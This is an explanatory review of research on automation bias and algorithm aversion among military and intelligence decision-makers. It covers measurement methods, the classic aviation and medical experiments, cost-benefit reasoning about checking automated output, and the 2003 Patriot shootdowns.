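# Automation bias and deference to AI among national security decision-makers

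## What automation bias and algorithm aversion are, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, for instance by accepting its wrong advice when contrary evidence is available. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to rely on a system less than its accuracy warrants, for instance by rejecting its correct advice. Psychologists were documenting automation bias among pilots by the early 1990s, and algorithm aversion got its name from research on forecasting. Both now matter in national security because officers, intelligence analysts and political leaders have to decide how far to believe software-generated assessments.

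Officials have always worked from judgments they could not check in person. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence itself as a delegation, in which decision-makers hand their senses and their sense-making to a service that can photograph a missile site or intercept a plotter's messages. AI systems now do part of that work, such as sifting sensor data and recognising targets (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend or rank options, while a person makes the decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists the American Maven system and Ukraine's Delta among those in the field, and says such software can assist with tasks including pattern prediction and drafting courses of action. Analysts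 also use AI assistants to summarise reports. An AI analyst is an AI system that itself produces intelligence assessments, such as a judgment of what an adversary intends. Adoption is quick, and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in the summer of 2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

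Suppose a neighbouring state is massing troops near a border. An official who has read the cables estimates a 20% chance of an attack this month. She then receives an AI analyst's report that gives a figure of 70%. She can stay at 20%, move to 70%, or settle somewhere between, and she settles on 45%.

Some of that movement may be deference, which means moving one's judgment toward an AI's assessment because the AI gave it. If the report mentions field hospitals that she had overlooked, and she raises her estimate because of them, she has learned something that she could have learned just as well from a junior clerk. If she raises it because the system is supposed to be good at such assessments, she has deferred. Deference can be sensible, but her final figure of 45% is not enough to tell whether it was sensible here.

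### Errors of commission and omission

A person makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice from a system, and an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no alert. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat these as the two usual forms of automation bias. A watch officer who orders a strike on a civilian truck because the software labelled it a launcher has made a commission error. If the officer fails to report real launchers shown on a second screen because the software gave no alert, that is an omission error. Commission errors are far easier to measure in experiments, because the researcher only has to give participants bad advice and see who follows it. The aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, for example, could not detect omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving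 advice.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a mistake made with a machine's help counts as automation bias only if there was accessible evidence against the machine's output. Evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise it as contradictory with reasonable effort. Evidence in the system that no operator could reach under the actual workload does not count. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may show the bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but has only received bad information if nothing contradicts it.

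Because of this condition, a head of state who sees only a one-page summary and not the intercepts behind it may be badly misled by an AI assessment without showing automation bias in this sense. The failure then lies in how the staff prepared the summary.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias the person never consults it, and in strong automation bias the person considers it but follows the system anyway. If the official moves to 45% without opening a cable which reports that the troops have no ammunition, her bias is weak. If she reads the cable, thinks it sound, and still moves to 45%, her bias is strong. The labels describe whether the bias persists after the person has considered the evidence, so weak automation bias can do just as much damage as strong.

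The example cited for the weak form is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. The example cited for the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory AI recommendation. The change improved the estimate in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38.

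The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 cases divided by all 560 assisted estimates. But this error could happen only where the expert had started out right and the AI was wrong, and most of the estimates did not meet both conditions. The rate among those that did must be higher, possibly much higher.

One can also object to calling these 38 cases bias, because the pathologists may have been unsure of themselves and reasonably judged that the software was more likely to be right. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration concerns the fit between reliance and the system's actual performance, so a person's confidence can help cause overtrust but isn't part of its definition. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with irregular earnings, knows that the scoring software was built on data with few such people, and accepts its high-risk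 label anyway. That officer does look biased, but the officer has a specific reason to doubt the software, and the pathologists may have had none. A trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues also cite is better evidence of bias. Among players who had independently concluded that a partner was very likely to defect, 6% cooperated when they got no advice, and 44% did so when they got advice to cooperate that was presented as AI-generated. The same advice had no significant effect when it was presented as coming from an expert.

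Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) observed that people often choose an inferior human's forecasts over a superior algorithm's, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Their experiments tested what people do after watching an algorithm make a mistake, but later writers have cited the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in those experiments who had not seen the algorithm err chose it more often than they chose themselves or another person. Rejecting an algorithm's advice is also not always aversion. An official who keeps an estimate at 20% because the AI analyst has a poor record on this adversary is relying on it about as much as it deserves.

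### Source preference, amount of reliance and over-reliance

Much of the apparent conflict in this field comes from studies that measure one of three different quantities and then discuss another.

Source preference means treating the same advice differently depending on whether it is said to come from an AI or a human. Logg and colleagues measured it by asking 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, giving them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and letting them guess again. The only difference was that some participants read that an algorithm had computed the figure, while others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. People moved 45% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm and 30% of the way when it was attributed to other people.

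The true weight was 164 pounds. The advice was almost perfect, so the participants who relied on it most were generally the most accurate. No one in the experiment received bad advice that they could have wrongly accepted.

The same limit applies when people prefer human advice. Suppose 200 officers read the same correct assessment, half of them told that it came from a human analyst and half that it came from an AI system. If the first group moved 60% of the way toward the assessment and the second group 50%, the result would show a preference for human advice. It would not show that the officers are safe from automation bias, because they might also have moved halfway toward a false AI assessment. Testing for that requires an experiment that includes wrong AI advice.

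The amount of reliance is how often, or how far, people follow a system, whether or not its advice is good. Over-reliance is reliance beyond what the system's accuracy warrants, so measuring it also requires a standard of correctness. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates the difference with a system that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. For example, if a system produces nine reports, six right and three wrong, two analysts who each accept six reports rely on it equally. If one accepts the six right reports and rejects the three wrong ones, all nine of that analyst's final answers are correct. If the other accepts the three wrong reports and three of the right ones, and rejects the remaining three, only three of that analyst's final answers are correct.

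Questionnaires measure trust, which is an attitude, rather than reliance, which is an action. A commander may dislike a system but follow it because there is no time to do anything else. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may give a system high trust ratings merely because it tends to agree with them. A survey finding that officers trust AI therefore does not show what they would do if it gave them a wrong assessment.

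### Switching rates and the four outcomes

Nearly all the experiments use the same design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question alone, sees a piece of advice, and answers again. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether the participant followed the machine or had already reached the same view independently.

When the answers are simple categories, such as friendly or hostile, the usual measure is the switching rate, which is the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after receiving advice. This rate is easy to compute but can be misleading. Suppose an officer classifies 100 images, the AI agrees with the officer's first answer on 80 of them, and the officer switches on ten of the other 20. The switching rate is 10%, which suggests little deference, but the officer switched in half of the disagreements. For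 this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's recommendation when it contradicted the person's own.

Neither number shows whether the switching was wise. For that, a study has to record whether the advice was right, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
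|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Missed correct advice (counted as algorithm aversion) |
| Advice is wrong | Commission error (counted as automation bias) | Correct rejection |

Calibrated reliance means following a system when it is likely to be right and not following it when it is likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated group's decisions therefore fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin code their trials this way.

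The reported rate of commission errors depends heavily on the denominator. If an AI is wrong in 20 trials out of 100 and people follow it in 10 of those 20, commission errors make up 10% of all trials and 50% of the trials in which the error was possible. Papers report both kinds of figure, sometimes for the same data, so a 10% rate in one study and a 50% rate in another may describe identical behaviour.

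The other is how to treat trials in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them because reliance can't be inferred from agreement. It counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and changes it after receiving wrong advice. An older convention counts any final answer that matches wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that ten used the older convention and ten used the stricter one. Studies using different conventions can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behavior. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so they provide little basis for claims about military officers or cabinet ministers.

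Even a score that combines the four outcomes can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice in four formats from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. The share of trials with appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% in the barest format to 66.9% in the richest because people followed the AI more often, while their ability to tell good advice from bad stayed about the same. Since the model was usually right, following it more often was enough to raise the score. If the model had usually been wrong, the richer format would have lowered the same people's score.

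### The weight of advice

Intelligence judgments often come as probabilities, and an official who goes from 20% to 45% has neither accepted nor rejected the AI's 70%. The measure for such cases is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the official, the weight is (45 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 25 / 50 = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway toward the advice. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 20% and 1 if she had adopted the 70%. If she had moved away from the advice, to 10%, the weight would be −0.2. Researchers commonly reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, as Logg and colleagues did, which keeps out-of-range values from affecting the averages but hides anyone who moved away from the advice.

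A weight of advice of 0.5 is large by ordinary standards. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. People generally give advice less weight than they should.

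But the 0.5 cannot show whether the official erred, because the right weight depends on how accurate she and the AI analyst each are. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for the simplest case, in which both estimates scatter around the truth without leaning to either side and their errors are independent:

best weight on advice = person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

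Error variance is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, so a smaller value means a better estimator. If the official and the AI analyst are equally good, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5, and her 45% is exactly right. If the AI's error variance is a third of hers, the best weight is 0.75. She should then have moved to 57.5%, so she relied on the AI too little. If her error variance is a third of the AI's, the best weight is 0.25. She should then have moved only to 32.5%, so she relied on the AI too much.

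Real cases don't fit the formula exactly. An official and an AI analyst who have read the same intercepts will share some errors, and if the AI's mistakes all lean toward alarm, its estimates don't scatter evenly, as the formula assumes. A single outcome also can't show whether an estimate was good. Even if the attack comes, the original 20% may have been right, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Judging whether 45% was a good answer requires a record of many forecasts by both the official and the system on similar questions, and such a record hardly exists for rare crises.

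Reliance on written assessments is harder to measure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard measures fit language models poorly, because those measures assume a single recommendation, a known right answer and a clear separation between the person's view and the machine's. An AI analyst built on a language model may produce three pages and then answer questions about them. If the official accepts its account of the troop movements but rejects its conclusion, it is unclear whether she has relied on it. She may also consult it from the start, which leaves no initial estimate to put into the formula.

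### Why one group can show both errors

The same people can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and a group with more of one doesn't necessarily have less of the other. Automation bias can occur only when the advice is wrong, and algorithm aversion only when it is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found both among the same West Point cadets. Similarly, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied on an algorithm too much where their own knowledge was more valuable, and too little where it was less valuable.

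For example, suppose a group of officers disagrees with an AI system on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 75 of them. The officers cannot tell its good advice from its bad, so they follow it 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. That means they accept correct advice 45 times and reject it 30 times, and they accept wrong advice 15 times and reject it 10 times. Their accuracy is 55%, below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

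The officers under-rely on the AI if judged by their total number of acceptances, but over-rely on it if judged by the wrong recommendations, more than half of which they accepted. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in published studies and resolve it by splitting the lost performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, while discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a perfect reader of the evidence could always tell which advice was right. If limited to 60 acceptances, as the officers were, this reader would accept 60 correct recommendations and reject all 25 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 85%. The gap between 100% and 85% is reliance loss, and the gap between 85% and the officers' 55% is discrimination loss. Two-thirds of the lost accuracy therefore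 comes from poor discrimination, and telling the officers to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not reduce that part.

Averages can also hide differences between people. Suppose a system is 75% accurate, and three of four officers accept everything it produces while the fourth accepts nothing. The group follows the system 75% of the time, so its reliance appears to match the system's accuracy perfectly. Yet three of the officers would act on every wrong assessment, and the fourth would reject even the correct ones.

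## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

People usually stop checking a machine gradually, after it has performed well for a while, and rarely make a decision to stop. Suppose a watch officer receives software that counts the vehicles in satellite images of a foreign barracks. In the first week she recounts every image herself, and the software is right each time. Each recount takes six minutes and she has cables to read, so in the second week she recounts one image in five. By the third month she recounts only when a number looks odd to her. But she has stopped looking closely at the barracks, so she no longer knows what would be odd. One morning the software misses a row of launchers under netting. She passes the count on and nobody notices the mistake. The software's record still looks perfect to her, and she has even less reason to recount the next image.

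Researchers call this decline in monitoring "complacency". It can begin with a sensible decision, since rechecking counts that are always right wastes time. But her early recounts also showed how often the software was wrong, and she lost that information when she stopped recounting.

### The founding experiments

The first studies came from aviation. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues reported a simulator experiment in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots complied although their instruments contradicted the advice, while only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. That result concerns wrong advice, and researchers had to present the same events to people with and without an aid to find out whether it also makes them less watchful when it gives no advice.

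Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target, pressed a button when one of four gauges entered a red zone, and pressed another when the aircraft passed a marker on a map. They faced 100 of these events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

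The aid did not announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these six wrong instructions on average, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses and those without it gave 83.68. The abstract of the published paper reports that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. On the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, the aided students gave 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students gave 71.85. Students with the aid therefore gave about 11 more correct responses on those events and about six fewer on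 the others. They were better off with the aid if every mistake did the same harm, but worse off if a mistake on an event that the aid got wrong did twice as much harm as any other.

Asked afterwards, the students put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was really 94%. They underrated the aid and still relied on it for much of their monitoring, which suggests that they did not stop watching because they trusted it too much. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations of automation bias in the research. Skitka and Mosier held that people use a machine's output as a shortcut to save the effort of looking. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review, traced both complacency and automation bias to overtrust. The students' low estimates fit the shortcut explanation better, but other results favour overtrust. In earlier work by Skitka, belief in the superior judgment of computers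 strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice when the contradicting data were easy to see. The NASA report does not settle whether the students who thought the aid most reliable made more errors, because its text reports that they made fewer, while the correlations in its table indicate the opposite.

Adding a second person did not help in a follow-up experiment with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and the map, but participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events whether they worked alone or with a partner. In the first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, and a colleague may have a similar effect.

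### Measuring the checks themselves

Skitka inferred inattention from missed events, but researchers measured checking directly in the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students described in the previous section. The prescribing system logged every time a student opened the drug reference. The researchers told students that the alerts could be wrong and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports that, in scenarios where students consulted the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without software support, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with incorrect ones. Students with incorrect alerts were also less likely to open the page that would have revealed the dangerous prescription, and those who did not open it made more errors.

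Among students who consulted the reference for a drug that the software had wrongly flagged, 46% still followed the false alert. Some may have compared the two sources and trusted the software more, while others may have read the reference without taking it in.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports signs that some people never checked an automated aid's diagnosis. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. They had to click on a reading to see it for ten seconds, so the researchers could compare the checks each person made with those the diagnosis required. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked every reading they needed, and few people who had checked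 them all accepted the wrong diagnosis. The 75% figure comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), who had only 24 participants, so the range is weak evidence of how common the error is elsewhere.

The division between weak and strong automation bias depends on whether the person considered the contrary evidence. These results complicate that division, because someone who opens the right page but fails to notice what it says does not fit neatly into either category. A log would record that the person had checked, and an organisation that counted only completed checks would conclude that its safeguard was working.

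### Why steady accuracy leaves more errors unnoticed

*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), compares studies from engineering psychology and health care. Kahn and colleagues quote its conclusion that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low.

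People probably keep checking a machine because they find errors. If a watch officer's software miscounts several images in one week, she catches some of the mistakes, trusts it less and recounts more images the next week. If the software is wrong on one image in 100 all year, she can recount for weeks without finding an error, and each recount seems like wasted effort. In the second of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, the aid's failures affected participants more strongly than its good performance did, which supports this explanation. Occasional visible failures therefore keep undoing the effect of a system's good record.

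The finding concerns the share of errors that people miss, and the total number missed can fall even as that share rises. Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 reports. The accurate one makes ten errors and its users catch two, while the erratic one makes 100 and its users catch 70. Users of the accurate system miss 80% of its errors, but they let through only eight wrong reports, compared with 30 from the erratic system. Kahn and colleagues also infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison they quote cannot quite show this, because a system that varies between high and low accuracy is both less consistent and less accurate on average, and either difference might explain why its users are more vigilant.

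Most of the older experiments used alarms, gauges and fault detectors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of people working with AI, published between 2015 and 2025 and covering 19,774 participants. Eleven of the studies came from health care and five from national security. In one experiment the review discusses, Nourani and colleagues found that users who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. In another, Duan and colleagues found that people carry trust from one AI system to the next, which they do not usually do with human colleagues. An official who has used a reliable translation tool for a year may therefore trust an AI analyst before seeing whether it is reliable.

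The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but fewer than half when it was wrong. No group started with wrong suggestions, so the study cannot show how much of the drop was due to the initial run of correct ones.

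### Workload, time pressure and difficulty of checking

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies and found that wrong advice from a system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if clinicians would have made 20 mistakes in 100 cases, wrong advice would raise the number to about 25. The review lists workload, task complexity and time limits among the factors that affect the bias. Later work suggests that these factors operate differently.

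Workload reduces the attention left for checking. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically where they had to diagnose something and where confirming the machine's answer was complicated. Researchers in engineering psychology had long thought that the bias arose only when people had several tasks at once, as the students in the flight simulator did. Lyell and Coiera's evidence was thin, because only 40 of the 890 papers they identified met their criteria, and few of those tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

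Experiments that manipulated workload have produced mixed results. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) interrupted some of the medical students and gave them harder scenarios, but neither change affected automation bias. Students who missed dangerous prescriptions even reported a lower mental load than those who caught them. But Romeo and Conti cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that recorded brain activity and found that harder decisions increased workload and contributed to over-reliance. The studies may be measuring different things. A hard task imposes a load on everyone, but a person who accepts the machine's answer does less work and so feels less of that load. A low reported load can therefore result from not checking, and does not show that a busy person would have checked more with less to do.

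People under heavy workload may also stop tracking a system's performance and fall back on their earlier opinion of its reliability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a 2024 study in which participants classified vessels, raises this possibility but does not test it, because its participants had only one task.

Time pressure limits how long people have to form their own view or reconsider the machine's. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, participants looked at a problem, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided. They stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and trusted their own judgment more when they had more time to look at the problem beforehand. The effect depended on the task, and people resisted wrong suggestions better on spatial reasoning problems even when short of time. By Jovchevski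 and colleagues' definition, a mistake is not automation bias if the person had ten seconds to do a check that takes ten minutes, and the fault lies with whoever set the pace.

The difficulty of checking matters even when there is plenty of time. A student pilot could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge, and a life-support operator needed two to four readings. An official checking an AI analyst's judgment that a neighbouring state intends to attack might have to read dozens of intercepts, some in a language she does not know, and they might not settle the question. The medical students spent 34% of their time on the drug reference in scenarios with three prescriptions but 20% in scenarios with eight, which contained more to check. Language models add another difficulty. The 2026 paper *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation makes people less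 likely to work out an alternative interpretation, which they would need to see that the recommendation was wrong.

How much of the decision the system takes over may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice forming on their aircraft. Wrong information harmed the pilots' decisions more when the aid recommended an action than when it only said where the ice was. By this reasoning, an AI analyst that recommends mobilisation should be more dangerous when wrong than one that only reports troop numbers. But in Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, 56 engineering students were equally complacent whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, also recommended a remedy, or carried out the remedy once they approved it.

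### When a check is worth making

A simple cost-benefit calculation shows when someone should stop checking. A check pays when

chance of error × chance the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose that a wrong vehicle count causes 100 hours of extra staff work if nobody catches it, that a recount takes six minutes, and that a recount has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake. The 50% figure is realistic, since the medical students who opened the reference that contradicted a false alert rejected the alert only 54% of the time. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 images, a recount saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.05 hours on average, or three minutes. That is less than the six minutes it takes, so the watch officer should not recount. If the software is wrong once in 100 images, a recount saves half an hour on average, so she should. At one error in 500 images, the average time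 saved equals the time the recount takes.

The break-even point moves a great deal when the other quantities change:

| Situation | Time for a check | Chance of finding an error | Loss if it gets through | A check pays if errors are more common than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 minutes | 50% | 100 hours | 1 in 500 |
| Slower check | 30 minutes | 50% | 100 hours | 1 in 100 |
| Error harder to spot | 6 minutes | 10% | 100 hours | 1 in 100 |
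| Greater loss | 6 minutes | 50% | 10,000 hours | 1 in 50,000 |

A heavy workload has the same effect as a slower check, because the officer has more valuable uses for each minute spent recounting. Time pressure can also make those minutes more valuable, and it can make the check less likely to catch an error. The last row shows why someone who is right to skip most checks on routine work may be badly wrong to skip the same six-minute check before a decision about war.

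The calculation assumes that the officer knows the error rate, which she usually does not. Suppose she recounts 300 images, which takes her 30 hours, and finds no mistake. Because she overlooks half of the software's mistakes, she had an 86% chance of finding nothing if it is wrong once in 1,000 images, and a 22% chance if it is wrong once in 100. If she had thought the two error rates equally likely at the start, she should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 21%. One more recount would then save about eight and a half minutes on average and take six, so she should still recount the next image, though most people would have stopped long before.

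The formula also leaves out what the officer learns about the error rate by checking. If she becomes convinced that the rate is below one in 500, she should stop recounting according to the formula. She will then find no evidence that could change her mind, even if an update makes the software worse. Recounting a few images at random can be worthwhile just to keep her estimate current, although each of those recounts takes more time than it saves.

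A more serious weakness is that an average error rate can hide where the errors are. Suppose the software is wrong once in 1,000 images overall, but once in 20 on the 1% of images that show something unusual, such as new camouflage. It is then wrong about once in 2,000 on the ordinary images. An officer who applied the overall rate would skip recounting both kinds, although recounting an unusual image saves two and a half hours on average, compared with a minute and a half for an ordinary one.

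Machine-learning systems are prone to errors when a case differs from the data used to build them. The 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may give a confident wrong answer in such a case, and that a busy clinician may no longer question it. International crises are unusual almost by definition, so an AI analyst's good record in quiet months is weaker evidence of its accuracy in a crisis than the number of correct reports suggests. An officer may also fail to recognise an unusual case, particularly if she has stopped checking routine reports.

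### Efficient delegation and over-reliance

If checking is not always worth the effort, some of what researchers call complacency may be good judgment. An officer whose software miscounts once in 1,000 images, with the errors spread evenly, should skip the recounts. She will then pass on every mistake the software makes, and she would get the worst possible score in an experiment that recorded only how often she accepted wrong counts.

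This objection applies only partly to the early experiments. The students in the flight simulator took part for course credit and lost nothing when they missed a red gauge, so they were arguably right to save themselves the effort. But the students without the aid had just as little to lose, and they noticed nearly all of the same events. If the aided students were using their attention better, they should have improved at something else. Skitka found no significant improvement in their joystick tracking, and they rated the task as just as difficult and their own effort as just as great as the unaided students did. Most of their gain came from the aid's correct announcements, and Skitka's measures show no benefit from watching the gauges less.

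The life-support experiment gives more support to the idea of efficient delegation. Participants with an automated aid managed faults better, did better on their secondary tasks and reported a lower workload than those without one. They were also complacent. A group can therefore do better on average by delegating and still check the automation too little.

The effort of checking cannot excuse an error when the person has already checked. The medical students who read that a drug was safe and still followed the false alert saved no time. They may have misread the page, or they may have thought the software more reliable than the reference, though the researchers had told them the opposite. Experiments that put the contrary evidence in front of people are therefore better evidence of bias than experiments that make people look for it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence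 use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial that is closer to current systems, in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

A few studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants made employment decisions about teachers with the help of an algorithm's scores. They followed the scores selectively. When teachers had similarly low scores, participants were more inclined to end the contracts of those with Moroccan-sounding names than those with Dutch ones. Experiments by Selten and colleagues and by Bashkirova and Krpan likewise pointed to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. This is not calibrated reliance, because an algorithm is no more accurate when its user agrees with it. People who question only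 unwelcome advice can miss errors in the advice they welcome. An official who already expects an attack might examine every reassuring report from an AI analyst and accept the alarming ones without checking them.

People who delegate efficiently should also check more when they learn that errors are common, when a mistake would do more harm or when a case is unusual, and less when a check takes longer. Kupfer and colleagues tested part of this with people who selected job applicants using an AI dashboard. Telling participants that the AI could be wrong made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking improved their decisions. Stressing that they were responsible for the outcome made no significant difference. The response to the warning about errors fits efficient delegation, but the reminder of responsibility did not test whether people check more when a mistake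 would do more harm.

A count of accepted errors is therefore not enough to show that a particular person relies on a system too much. An evaluator also needs to know the system's error rate on each kind of case, the effort a check takes, the harm a mistake would do, and which outputs the person checked. If the watch officer skipped the ordinary images and recounted those with new camouflage, she delegated well, even if a wrong count sometimes got through. If she checked neither kind, or saw the launchers and still reported the software's number, she relied on it too much.

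## Military incidents in which people followed or overrode automated systems

In an experiment, a log can record whether someone opened the page that contradicted the machine. After a real shootdown, investigators have to reconstruct what operators checked from recordings and from the memories of people who were tired and under threat. They can often establish what the system displayed, how much time the crew had and what the crew had been trained to do, but they can rarely be sure what an individual operator was thinking.

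### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other features. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

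On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the jet.

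The symbol was wrong, but the battery's crew had almost no way of knowing. The Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to the airmen. Coalition aircraft also answered a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay and could not see the wider air picture. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and the descending jet met them. FlightGlobal (2004), drawing on the separate American investigation, also reports that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor.

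This crew probably did not show automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because their definition requires accessible evidence against the machine's output. The crew's best chance of discovering the mistake was to wait, since the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had obeyed its rules of engagement, but listed those rules as a contributory factor, along with the software's broad criteria and training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system.

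The other shootdown followed on 2 April, after commanders had added a safeguard. Hawley (2017), the psychologist who led the Army's study of how Patriot operators had performed, describes the change in *Patriot Wars*. Units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile launched. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but launchers in automatic mode fire once they are ready, and the first available one did. The interceptor detected no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby.

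US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also mistook the jet for a missile. Each report made everyone more confident that the others were right, and the command centre ordered two launches.

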